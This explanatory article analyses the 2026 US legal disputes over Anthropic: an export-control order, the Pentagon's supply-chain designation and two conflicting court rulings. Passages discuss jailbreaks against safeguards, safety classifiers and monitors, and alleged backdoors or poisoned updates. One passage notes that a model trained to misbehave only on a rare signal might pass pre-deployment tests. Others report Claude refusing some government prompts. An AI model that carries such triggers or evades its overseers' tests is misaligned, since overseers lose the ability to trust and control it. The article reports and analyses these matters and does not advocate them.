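# Export Controls, Procurement Rules and the Oversight of Frontier AI After the 2026 Anthropic Disputes

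## What are these legal instruments, and how do users reach a frontier model?

In 2026 the United States government twice used older laws against Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. In February and March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide for 18 days. The disputes concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Congress had written the laws mainly to address foreign access to sensitive technology and tampering with government computer systems. It is unclear how well they fit AI models, especially those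 that people use over the internet without receiving a copy.

### Three ways to deliver a model

A model consists mostly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Much of the legal argument depends on who has both in a given case.

Most people never hold a model's weights. They have API access, which means they send requests to the provider's servers, where the weights are kept, and get answers back. (An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another. Chat apps work on the same principle.) The provider controls nearly everything. It can store what passes through, put filters around the model, replace one version with another, close an account, or switch the model off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government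 directive to suspend access* (2026), the company kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and it monitored use to detect and shut down successful attacks. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Within hours both models were unavailable, and hundreds of millions of people had lost access to Fable 5.

Agencies with classified work usually need a different arrangement, in which the developer supplies a copy of the model and a cloud company or defence contractor runs it inside a protected environment. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, in this way since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), described how little the developer can do once such a copy is running. Anthropic cannot see the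 Pentagon's prompts or alter the model. It also cannot shut the model down, which only the Pentagon and the host can do. The copy is static, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change it, the company has to train a new model that replaces it entirely, and the cloud providers and the Pentagon test that model before approving it for use.

The court took these facts from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut. A Pentagon memorandum from March had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the August ruling, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had any backdoor into deployed models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of a separate appeals ruling in September, the judges in that case answered that Anthropic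 shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot stay with an old one forever. The two points are compatible, since a developer that cannot control the running copy can still have a good deal of influence over its successor.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies, change those copies, or recall them, so its last real decision is whether to publish the weights. A downloader with some skill can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Each person or company that runs a copy is in effect its provider, with a provider's power to monitor it or turn it off.

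The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was mainly about copies in protected clouds, and the Commerce order mainly affected API access. Neither involved open weights. The categories overlapped somewhat. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose experience with Claude the government later cited in court, had been using Anthropic's commercial model, and the Commerce order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom may work with the weights directly. The form of delivery matters because it affects which fears are realistic. For example, a provider can cut off an API customer in minutes but cannot do the same to a copy running on somebody else's classified network.

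### What limits the use of a model

Developers restrict their models in three layers, and only some of these work without the customer's cooperation.

The deepest layer is training, in which a developer teaches the model to decline certain requests. These refusals are part of the weights, so they go wherever the weights go, including onto classified networks. The D.C. Circuit described Anthropic's approach in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the September appeals ruling. The company has blocked Claude from specific tasks, such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a constitution, a document of general principles about matters like balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Jailbreaks can still get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, and Anthropic said in June that it suspects no provider can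 yet make a model fully resistant to them. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock some information in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Testers had found no universal jailbreaks in Fable 5, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the model, that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. They run on the same servers as the model or on adjacent ones, so whoever operates the servers decides whether to use them and what happens when they flag something. On its commercial service, Anthropic operates safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. The Northern District of California found that Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything,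 and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

Usage restrictions are contract terms in which a developer forbids certain uses of its model. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's platform partners were looser than those for ordinary customers, and permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These were the two restrictions Anthropic would not give up.

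How effective a usage restriction is in practice depends on how the model is delivered. With API access, the provider may notice a breach and can close the account, so the contract has some technical backing. In a protected cloud, the developer learns of a breach only if someone tells it, and then it can complain, decline to renew, or go to court. The Northern District of California called the Pentagon's usage policy a purely contractual limit that Anthropic is "incapable of enforcing" by technical means. Refusals trained into the model work imperfectly in every form of delivery, unless someone downloads the model and trains them away. The developer controls classifiers only where it runs the servers itself.

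The two courts differed partly because they focused on different layers of restriction. The California judge emphasized that the disputed restrictions existed only as written terms. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had, more than once, stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one known case, the commercial model refused some of the CDC's prompts in 2025, and Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the appeals court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would manipulate Claude's design to keep it from national-security work. The concern was that Anthropic might later train a written restriction into the model. Nothing in the California record indicates that Anthropic had done this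 with the two disputed uses, although a developer could do so through training.

### The three instruments

The government could use three kinds of legal power: export controls, ordinary procurement and supply-chain exclusion. Supply-chain exclusion rests on two statutes with different procedures, so it has two rows in the table below.

| Instrument | What it regulates | What triggers it | Who decides | Notice and review for the company |
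|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Transfers of goods, software and technology abroad or to foreign persons | The item, the destination, the recipient or the end use; or a letter to one company | Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department | A letter can take effect at once, without a hearing; court review is narrow |
| Ordinary procurement | What an agency buys, from whom and on what terms | The agency's needs; for suspension or debarment, misconduct or serious failure to perform | Contracting officers; a designated official for suspension and debarment | Losing bidders can protest; a company facing debarment gets notice and a chance to answer |
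| Supply-chain exclusion, defence statute (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Information technology for the military's national security systems | A written finding that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available | The Secretary of Defense, the Army, the Navy or the Air Force | No advance hearing in the statute; Congress receives notice; the Secretary may withhold reasons, and courts cannot review the withholding |
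| Supply-chain exclusion, 2018 act (41 U.S.C. 4713) | Information technology, including cloud services, for executive agencies generally | The same kind of written finding | The head of the agency, after a joint recommendation by its acquisition and information chiefs | 30 days to respond, which the agency can postpone in urgent cases; petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |

**Export controls** are meant to keep technology with military value away from hostile governments and weapons programmes. The Commerce Department regulates "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company needs a BIS licence to export a controlled item to a restricted destination or buyer. The rules also cover intangible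 items. Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the EAR's definition of "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing such technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. The requirement covers specified exports and applies immediately, with no public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) traces this power to a provision about activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce does not publish these letters, but it has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards a broader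 public rule. A company that receives one can challenge it mainly through appeals within Commerce or constitutional claims, because the 2018 act exempts most decisions of this kind from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute businesses normally use to challenge federal agencies in court.

Before June 2026 export controls on AI were almost entirely controls on chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule briefly added model weights to the list of controlled items, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The June order was, according to Rozenshtein, the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to a model. (Rozenshtein, a law professor, also filed a brief in support of Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon. He nevertheless considered the legal basis for the Commerce order plausible.)

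In **ordinary procurement**, the government acts as a customer. An agency chooses its vendors and negotiates terms, and if a vendor refuses a term the agency considers essential, the agency can buy elsewhere. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include in all its contracts for AI services an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it wanted to switch suppliers. In the California case, nobody disputed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

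Procurement law has harsher tools for suppliers the government cannot rely on. Suspension temporarily bars a company from new federal contracts, usually during an investigation. Debarment bars it for a fixed period, generally no more than three years. Typical grounds are fraud, other serious dishonesty, or a record of failing to perform. Either measure normally applies across the whole executive branch, so the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's procurement rulebook, requires officials to notify the company of the reasons, give it a chance to contest them, and use these measures to protect the government, not to punish.

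**Supply-chain exclusion** addresses a danger that debarment handles badly: a supplier with a clean record whose product could let someone sabotage, spy on or disrupt a government system. According to the Northern District of California, Congress passed what is now section 3252 in 2010 because it was concerned that the globalization of the information technology industry had left the military open to attacks on its networks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. The statute omits debarment's hearing procedures, and the court presumed this was because most such adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights. The statute does require consultation within the Pentagon, a written determination and a notice to Congress that discusses the milder measures the Pentagon considered.

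Congress loosened these requirements in December 2024. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* show that the Secretary previously needed a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the department's intelligence chief. The Secretary must now consult "procurement or other relevant officials" instead, although the Pentagon's own regulations still call for the intelligence assessment. The power is fairly narrow. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for sensitive military systems, but it doesn't cover other agencies' purchases or a defence contractor's unrelated business with the same supplier.

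The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gave similar powers to executive agencies in general and created a council to coordinate them. As codified, the Act requires an agency to tell the supplier what it is considering and, as far as security allows, why. If the head of the agency finds an urgent national security interest, the agency can exclude the supplier first and give notice afterwards. The agency must review each determination every year and may not exclude a company solely because it is foreign-owned. The authority expires at the end of 2033.

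The Pentagon relied on both statutes when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The statutes define that term in different words, and challenges under the 2018 act can go only to the D.C. Circuit, so the company had to bring two cases. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the California court ruled for Anthropic in August, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act in September.

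## Does supply-chain law cover an AI developer that limits how its model is used?

The two courts gave opposite answers under different statutes. The California judge held that section 3252, the military's own supply-chain law, did not cover Anthropic's conduct. A divided D.C. Circuit panel held that section 4713, part of the 2018 act, did cover it. Hegseth had used both statutes on the same day, relying on largely the same four-page memorandum. The rulings differed partly because the statutes are worded differently, and partly because the judges disagreed over how far to trust the Pentagon's judgment of its supplier.

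### From an ultimatum to two rulings

Anthropic was an established military supplier before the dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had cleared the company for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute began that autumn, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

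At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. He warned that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

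At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." The company was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform.

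The formal findings came after the posts. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had been negotiating the contract with Amodei, and his memorandum on the risk is dated Monday, March 2, one business day later. Hegseth made his determinations under both statutes on March 3, and Anthropic received a letter for each the next day, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it did not receive the determination behind the 2018-act letter until March 19. According to Quartz (2026), the Pentagon had never before applied the supply-chain risk label to an American company.

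The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. (Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, dated the order March 5; Bot Mutiny's account of the appeal gives March 6.) The negotiations had continued. On the morning of March 4, the day the letters arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

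Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9. On March 26 Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that restored the situation as it was before February 27 while she considered the case. GSA brought Anthropic's products back on April 3. The injunction left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means, and it did not affect the exclusion under the 2018 act, which was before the D.C. Circuit.

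The D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the exclusion. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during an active military conflict. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and expedited the case, but it did not rule on the merits. So for the next five months, one designation was blocked while the other remained in force.

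On August 27, Judge Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, a final ruling made without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, published on March 2, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) had called the designation "political theater" and predicted that it would not hold up in court. So far, Judge Lin's ruling is consistent with that prediction and the D.C. Circuit's is not.

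### What the two statutes say

The two definitions of supply-chain risk share much of their language, and the differences matter a good deal.

| | Section 3252 (defence statute) | Section 4713 (2018 act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
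| The target | A national security system, for example one used for intelligence, military command or weapons | Covered information technology more widely |
| The effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" the product or the information on it |
| Findings required | In writing: exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply-chain risk, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, plus the class of procurement actions they cover |
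| Notice | To congressional committees, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered; none to the supplier beforehand | To the supplier beforehand, with a chance to respond; in urgent cases, as soon as practicable afterwards |
| Court | A federal district court, under the general law on agency decisions | The D.C. Circuit only |

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to help design a biological weapon. The developer has shaped the product's design in a way that denies some users a function they asked for. If "manipulate" means to control something skilfully, this comes close to meeting the definition in the 2018 act, even if the developer had good reasons. The refusal is much harder to fit under section 3252, which covers only sabotage or subversion of a military system by an adversary.

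Read literally, the 2018 act also covers every major AI developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. It even covers ordinary software companies that lock features customers haven't paid for. The statute therefore needs a limit. One possibility is to require hostile or deceptive intent, which would keep honest suppliers outside the definition. Another is to rely on the two written findings, which would leave the definition broad but allow exclusion only when it is necessary and no milder measure would work. The effectiveness of the second limit would depend on how willing courts are to check the findings.

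### Could Anthropic interfere with a deployed model?

Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, that the model could contain hidden backdoors, and that it could "drift", degrading as Anthropic introduced new data. It also warned that a vendor could slip vulnerabilities into a modified version. Evidence about how the Pentagon runs Claude undermined most of these technical concerns.

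In a declaration dated March 17, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leadership would alter Claude or even shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, on March 24, dropped the claim about a remote shut-off and discussed only model updates. Anthropic cannot reach running copies of Claude, and government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern."

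The backdoor claim was no better supported. Judge Lin found nothing in the administrative record, the documents on which an agency bases its decision, explaining how a backdoor would technically work. The Pentagon said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or accidental intrusions, but it did not claim that the audit had found any.

The concern about drift rests on a misunderstanding, because a deployed copy of the model is static and Anthropic cannot feed new data into it. Most of the concerns in the memorandum would have been reasonable for a customer with API access, whose provider can change or withdraw the model at any time, but they did not apply to the Pentagon's arrangement.

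The risk of a poisoned update is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic alone trains each new version. The safeguard is testing before approval. Cloud companies and the Pentagon's own evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, and the Pentagon decides whether and when to install a new version.

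Testing has limits, since nobody can try every prompt, and a model trained to misbehave only in response to a rare signal might pass. The government could have built a case on this, but it offered no evidence that its own tests would miss such tampering, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the appeal hearing in May, however, the opacity of these models worked in the government's favour. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable, and that Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box." They were right about the technology, but the description also fits the models of the Pentagon's other AI vendors. To single out Anthropic, the government needed a reason to think that this company in particular might tamper with its product.

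### Judge Lin's ruling

The government argued that it could not trust Anthropic. Its lawyers said that the company's hostile statements in the press and its questions about how the Pentagon used Claude raised the risk that it would commit sabotage if it did not get its way in the negotiations. Judge Lin thought this conclusion did not follow. She read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly, negotiated politely for months and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or insisting stubbornly on contract terms. If it did, the Secretary could designate any supplier he found arrogant or difficult, and the statute's limits would have no effect.

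Two incidents were supposed to show otherwise. One was the CDC's trouble with refused prompts, but nothing suggested that the agency had suspected malice. In the other, an unnamed Anthropic executive had apparently questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. The record did not show whether the executive was concerned about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. Amodei told the Pentagon before the February posts that Anthropic had no objection.

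The memorandum also accused Anthropic of demanding an "approval role" in military decisions. Michael later explained that this referred to a December 2025 meeting, at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. Judge Lin treated this as an offer to be flexible. A commander might instead consider it a serious inconvenience to have to reach a supplier before an operation can proceed. But a customer can see that requirement in the contract terms and refuse it, as the Pentagon did.

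The procedure was also flawed. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measures were reasonably available, but Judge Lin found no sign that anyone had studied the alternatives. The statute required Hegseth to discuss them in his letters to congressional committees, but all six letters were identical and discussed none. The obvious alternative was to use the ordinary procurement rules to stop buying Claude. The government replied that those rules would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor, but the memorandum had not mentioned this problem, and procurement law already restricts subcontracts with debarred companies. The Pentagon's regulations also require its intelligence chief to assess the risk, but Michael, who ran a different office and was negotiating the contract, did so instead.

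Judge Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. Hegseth had announced the result on a Friday, but the memorandum meant to justify it was dated the following Monday. Until then, nobody in the government had documented a supply-chain concern about Anthropic. Michael's friendly email of March 4 was hard to reconcile with his description of the company two days earlier as an unacceptable threat to national security. The government's later behaviour was also hard to reconcile with that description. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

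The same evidence supported the ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government could then escape liability by proving that it would have acted the same way without them. The posts attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology, and Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms silently. Judge Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic had worked under its restrictions for two years with top-level clearances and consistent praise.

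She also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process. She relied heavily on the D.C. Circuit's decisions, especially one issued nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company." Before labelling an organization a security risk, the government must warn it, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it reply, unless the government can show a particular need for urgency. In a reply, Anthropic could quickly have explained that it had no way to switch off the Pentagon's copies of Claude.

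By this time, government lawyers had conceded that no statute authorized the ban Hegseth had posted on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude in its accounts department. The lawyers asked the court to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, but he had never withdrawn the post, and the government had refused to agree to an injunction against it. Law firms had advised defence contractors to reconsider their ties with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Judge Lin treated the post as an official order and held it unlawful.

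Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation set aside and to a permanent injunction. Anthropic lost one claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, had filed a brief for the government in the appeal. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed that national security should not end judicial review, but argued that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good argument for refusing to buy from Anthropic, but it less clearly supports calling the company an adversary, which section 3252 required.

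### The appeal ruling and the dissent

The 2018 act covers "any person", so the D.C. Circuit did not have to identify an adversary. The majority first cited the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had already blocked some government work. It also cited a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation overseas, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. In the majority's view, this was enough to support the conclusion that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a security risk of the kind the act covers.

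The argument works only if the act covers suppliers who mean no harm. Anthropic had argued that Congress was worried about hostile states and other bad actors, and that the definition should be read with them in mind. CCIA quotes the majority's answer that to "manipulate" is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" is "to decline to grant or allow." Neither word implies a bad motive or secrecy. The majority considered what Anthropic does and treated its reasons as irrelevant.

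The statute's wording partly supports this reading. Congress attached "maliciously" to the introduction of unwanted functions but did not repeat it before "manipulate", and it wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary." But "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and the word "otherwise" suggests that the earlier items are examples of the same thing. Almost any verb also has an innocent dictionary meaning when read alone. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority on these grounds and argued that Congress's own words about the threats it had in mind weigh against this reading.

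Judge Henderson's dissent focused on the definition. Using the same rules of interpretation as the majority, and the legislative history, she concluded that the act concerns nefarious actors who subvert systems through deception. At the hearing she had told the lawyers that she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Her main objection was that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to manipulate its product, rather than merely at risk of doing so, because enforcing the restriction is itself the manipulation.

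The majority's definition treats a supplier that states its restrictions in the contract the same as a saboteur and leaves the Secretary to tell them apart, which is a serious problem for the majority's reading. The supplier has given the buyer the information it needs to test the product, negotiate or go elsewhere. Governments need special powers against sabotage because a saboteur hides that information.

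The majority's worry about future versions is still reasonable, since the Pentagon cannot inspect Claude's values by reading its weights. Suppose Anthropic had signed the any-lawful-use clause while still believing that Claude was unsafe for autonomous weapons. Its next model might have been reluctant to help with them, whether or not anyone at the company intended this, and the Pentagon would have had to discover that by testing. Such reluctance would be a performance risk, and a large one during a war, but buyers usually deal with performance risks through specifications, acceptance tests and a second supplier.

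The court also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly, given its reasons and then allowed a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Anthropic asked for reconsideration, received the Pentagon's decision in June and filed a second petition, which the court considered together with the first and also denied. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The panel's April order refusing a stay, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), had already traced the determination to Anthropic's refusal.

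### How far the rulings conflict

The two rulings on the meaning of "supply chain risk" can both stand because Judge Lin interpreted section 3252 and the D.C. Circuit interpreted section 4713. An American company could be "any person" who might "manipulate" a product under section 4713 without being "an adversary" who might "subvert" a military system under section 3252, though that result is a little strange. Congress may even have intended section 4713, the later law, to be broader. It gave suppliers more protection under that law, including advance notice in ordinary cases, which would make sense if it expected the law to be used against companies with rights to defend.

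The disagreement about the evidence is harder to reconcile. Judge Lin saw one executive's unexplained question about an operation, followed by Amodei's assurance that there was no objection, while the majority saw a dispute that left the Pentagon unsure of its own software. She considered the CDC episode a fault in a commercial product that Anthropic had helped to repair, and the majority counted refusals of government requests as proof that Anthropic can and does block its customers. Neither account is false. The majority asked whether the Pentagon could reasonably worry, and it gave the Pentagon's answer extra deference on questions of national security. Judge Lin said that even with maximum deference she could find no articulable reason to suspect sabotage.

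Both statutes also require a finding that no less intrusive measure would work. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had not seriously looked for one. But the D.C. Circuit, reviewing a determination that drew largely on the same memorandum, rejected Anthropic's argument that the exclusion was arbitrary. The statutes' wording cannot explain the different outcomes, since the two provisions are almost identical on this point.

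The free-speech holdings come closest to contradicting each other. Both concern the motive behind decisions that one man made on the same day. The order of events somewhat supports the majority. On February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation unless Anthropic accepted the contract term. Anthropic could probably have avoided the label by signing. Judge Lin disagreed. She noted that the government now claimed to fear secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said, and that it had never mentioned supply-chain risk before the dispute reached the newspapers. The first point seems weak, because government lawyers made that claim months after an ultimatum that had offered Anthropic a way out. The second is stronger, because Amodei had already published a long essay on surveillance and autonomous weapons in January, and the press had been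 covering the dispute for weeks.

But the two courts also judged different measures. Judge Lin considered the designation along with the President's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. Together, these measures were broad enough to look like punishment. A refusal to sign a Pentagon contract cannot explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude, and Hegseth's ban had no lawful basis. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld covers the Pentagon's own supply chain, so it is much easier to connect with a disagreement over how the Pentagon may use the product.

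The statutes again differ on due process, since only the 2018 act has a procedure for notifying the supplier, with an exception for urgent cases. But Judge Lin based her ruling on the Constitution, which applies whatever a statute permits, and she saw no emergency because the Pentagon planned to keep using the supplier's software for six months. Her reliance on the Hesai decision makes this issue particularly awkward for the D.C. Circuit, which now has two rulings from the same summer on when a company must be told the case against it.

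### Where the label stands

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (The Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Judge Lin's ruling. As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are not many, but the dissent and the conflict with Judge Lin's ruling in California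 make the prediction plausible.

In the other case, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A Ninth Circuit decision could settle what section 3252 means, but it could not lift the exclusion under the 2018 act.

For now, the Pentagon can use the 2018 act to keep Claude out of its contracts and out of subcontracts for its work. The August ruling went against the designation under section 3252, the President's order as agencies carried it out, and the ban on contractors' private dealings. Civilian agencies may buy from Anthropic. As of April, according to Wiley, the government had not issued a wider exclusion order under the 2018 act, and the September ruling did not create one.

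The position of defence contractors is less clear. During the California case the government said that they could use Claude for commercial work and for work for other agencies. It also accepted that a contractor could use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told the contractor not to. But those assurances concerned section 3252, and the remaining exclusion rests on the other statute. After the appeal ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. Hegseth had no power to order much of that, so a contractor that eliminated the products would largely be doing so voluntarily.

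## Can government contracts set the rules for frontier AI?

The supply-chain designation followed a failed negotiation in which the Pentagon and Anthropic each tried to write rules for military AI into a purchase agreement. Governments have long used purchasing to set rules for an industry, since a company that wants a large customer will usually accept that customer's conditions. Frontier AI developers set conditions too, and an agency that accepts a developer's usage policy agrees to limits on its own conduct that no legislature has voted on.

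### How terms spread beyond the two parties

The government's terms reach subcontractors through flow-down clauses, which require a main contractor to include those terms in its subcontracts. The "all lawful uses" term that the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic covered contractors and subcontractors as well as the military. In March 2026, GSA proposed a similar AI clause for civilian agencies. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), the draft would require a contractor to secure the government's rights from its AI providers at any tier below it.

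The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to vouch for its AI provider's compliance with the whole clause, even though it uses the provider's service under a click-through agreement it could not negotiate. It could ask the provider to change its terms, find another provider, or give up the sale. If enough such companies complain, the provider has a reason to change its terms for all customers.

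A seller's terms can also restrict how the government uses a model. The companies that ran Claude for the Pentagon had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so the policy's prohibitions applied to military work on their platforms.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's reasons

Hegseth set out the demand in the AI strategy issued on January 9 by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." Defense One (2026) explained that a use of AI would then need to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

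A model can perform badly even when its use is lawful. The strategy put speed first here too. Hegseth wanted the latest models deployed within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He also told officials to treat slowness as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning that models do not reliably act as people intend.

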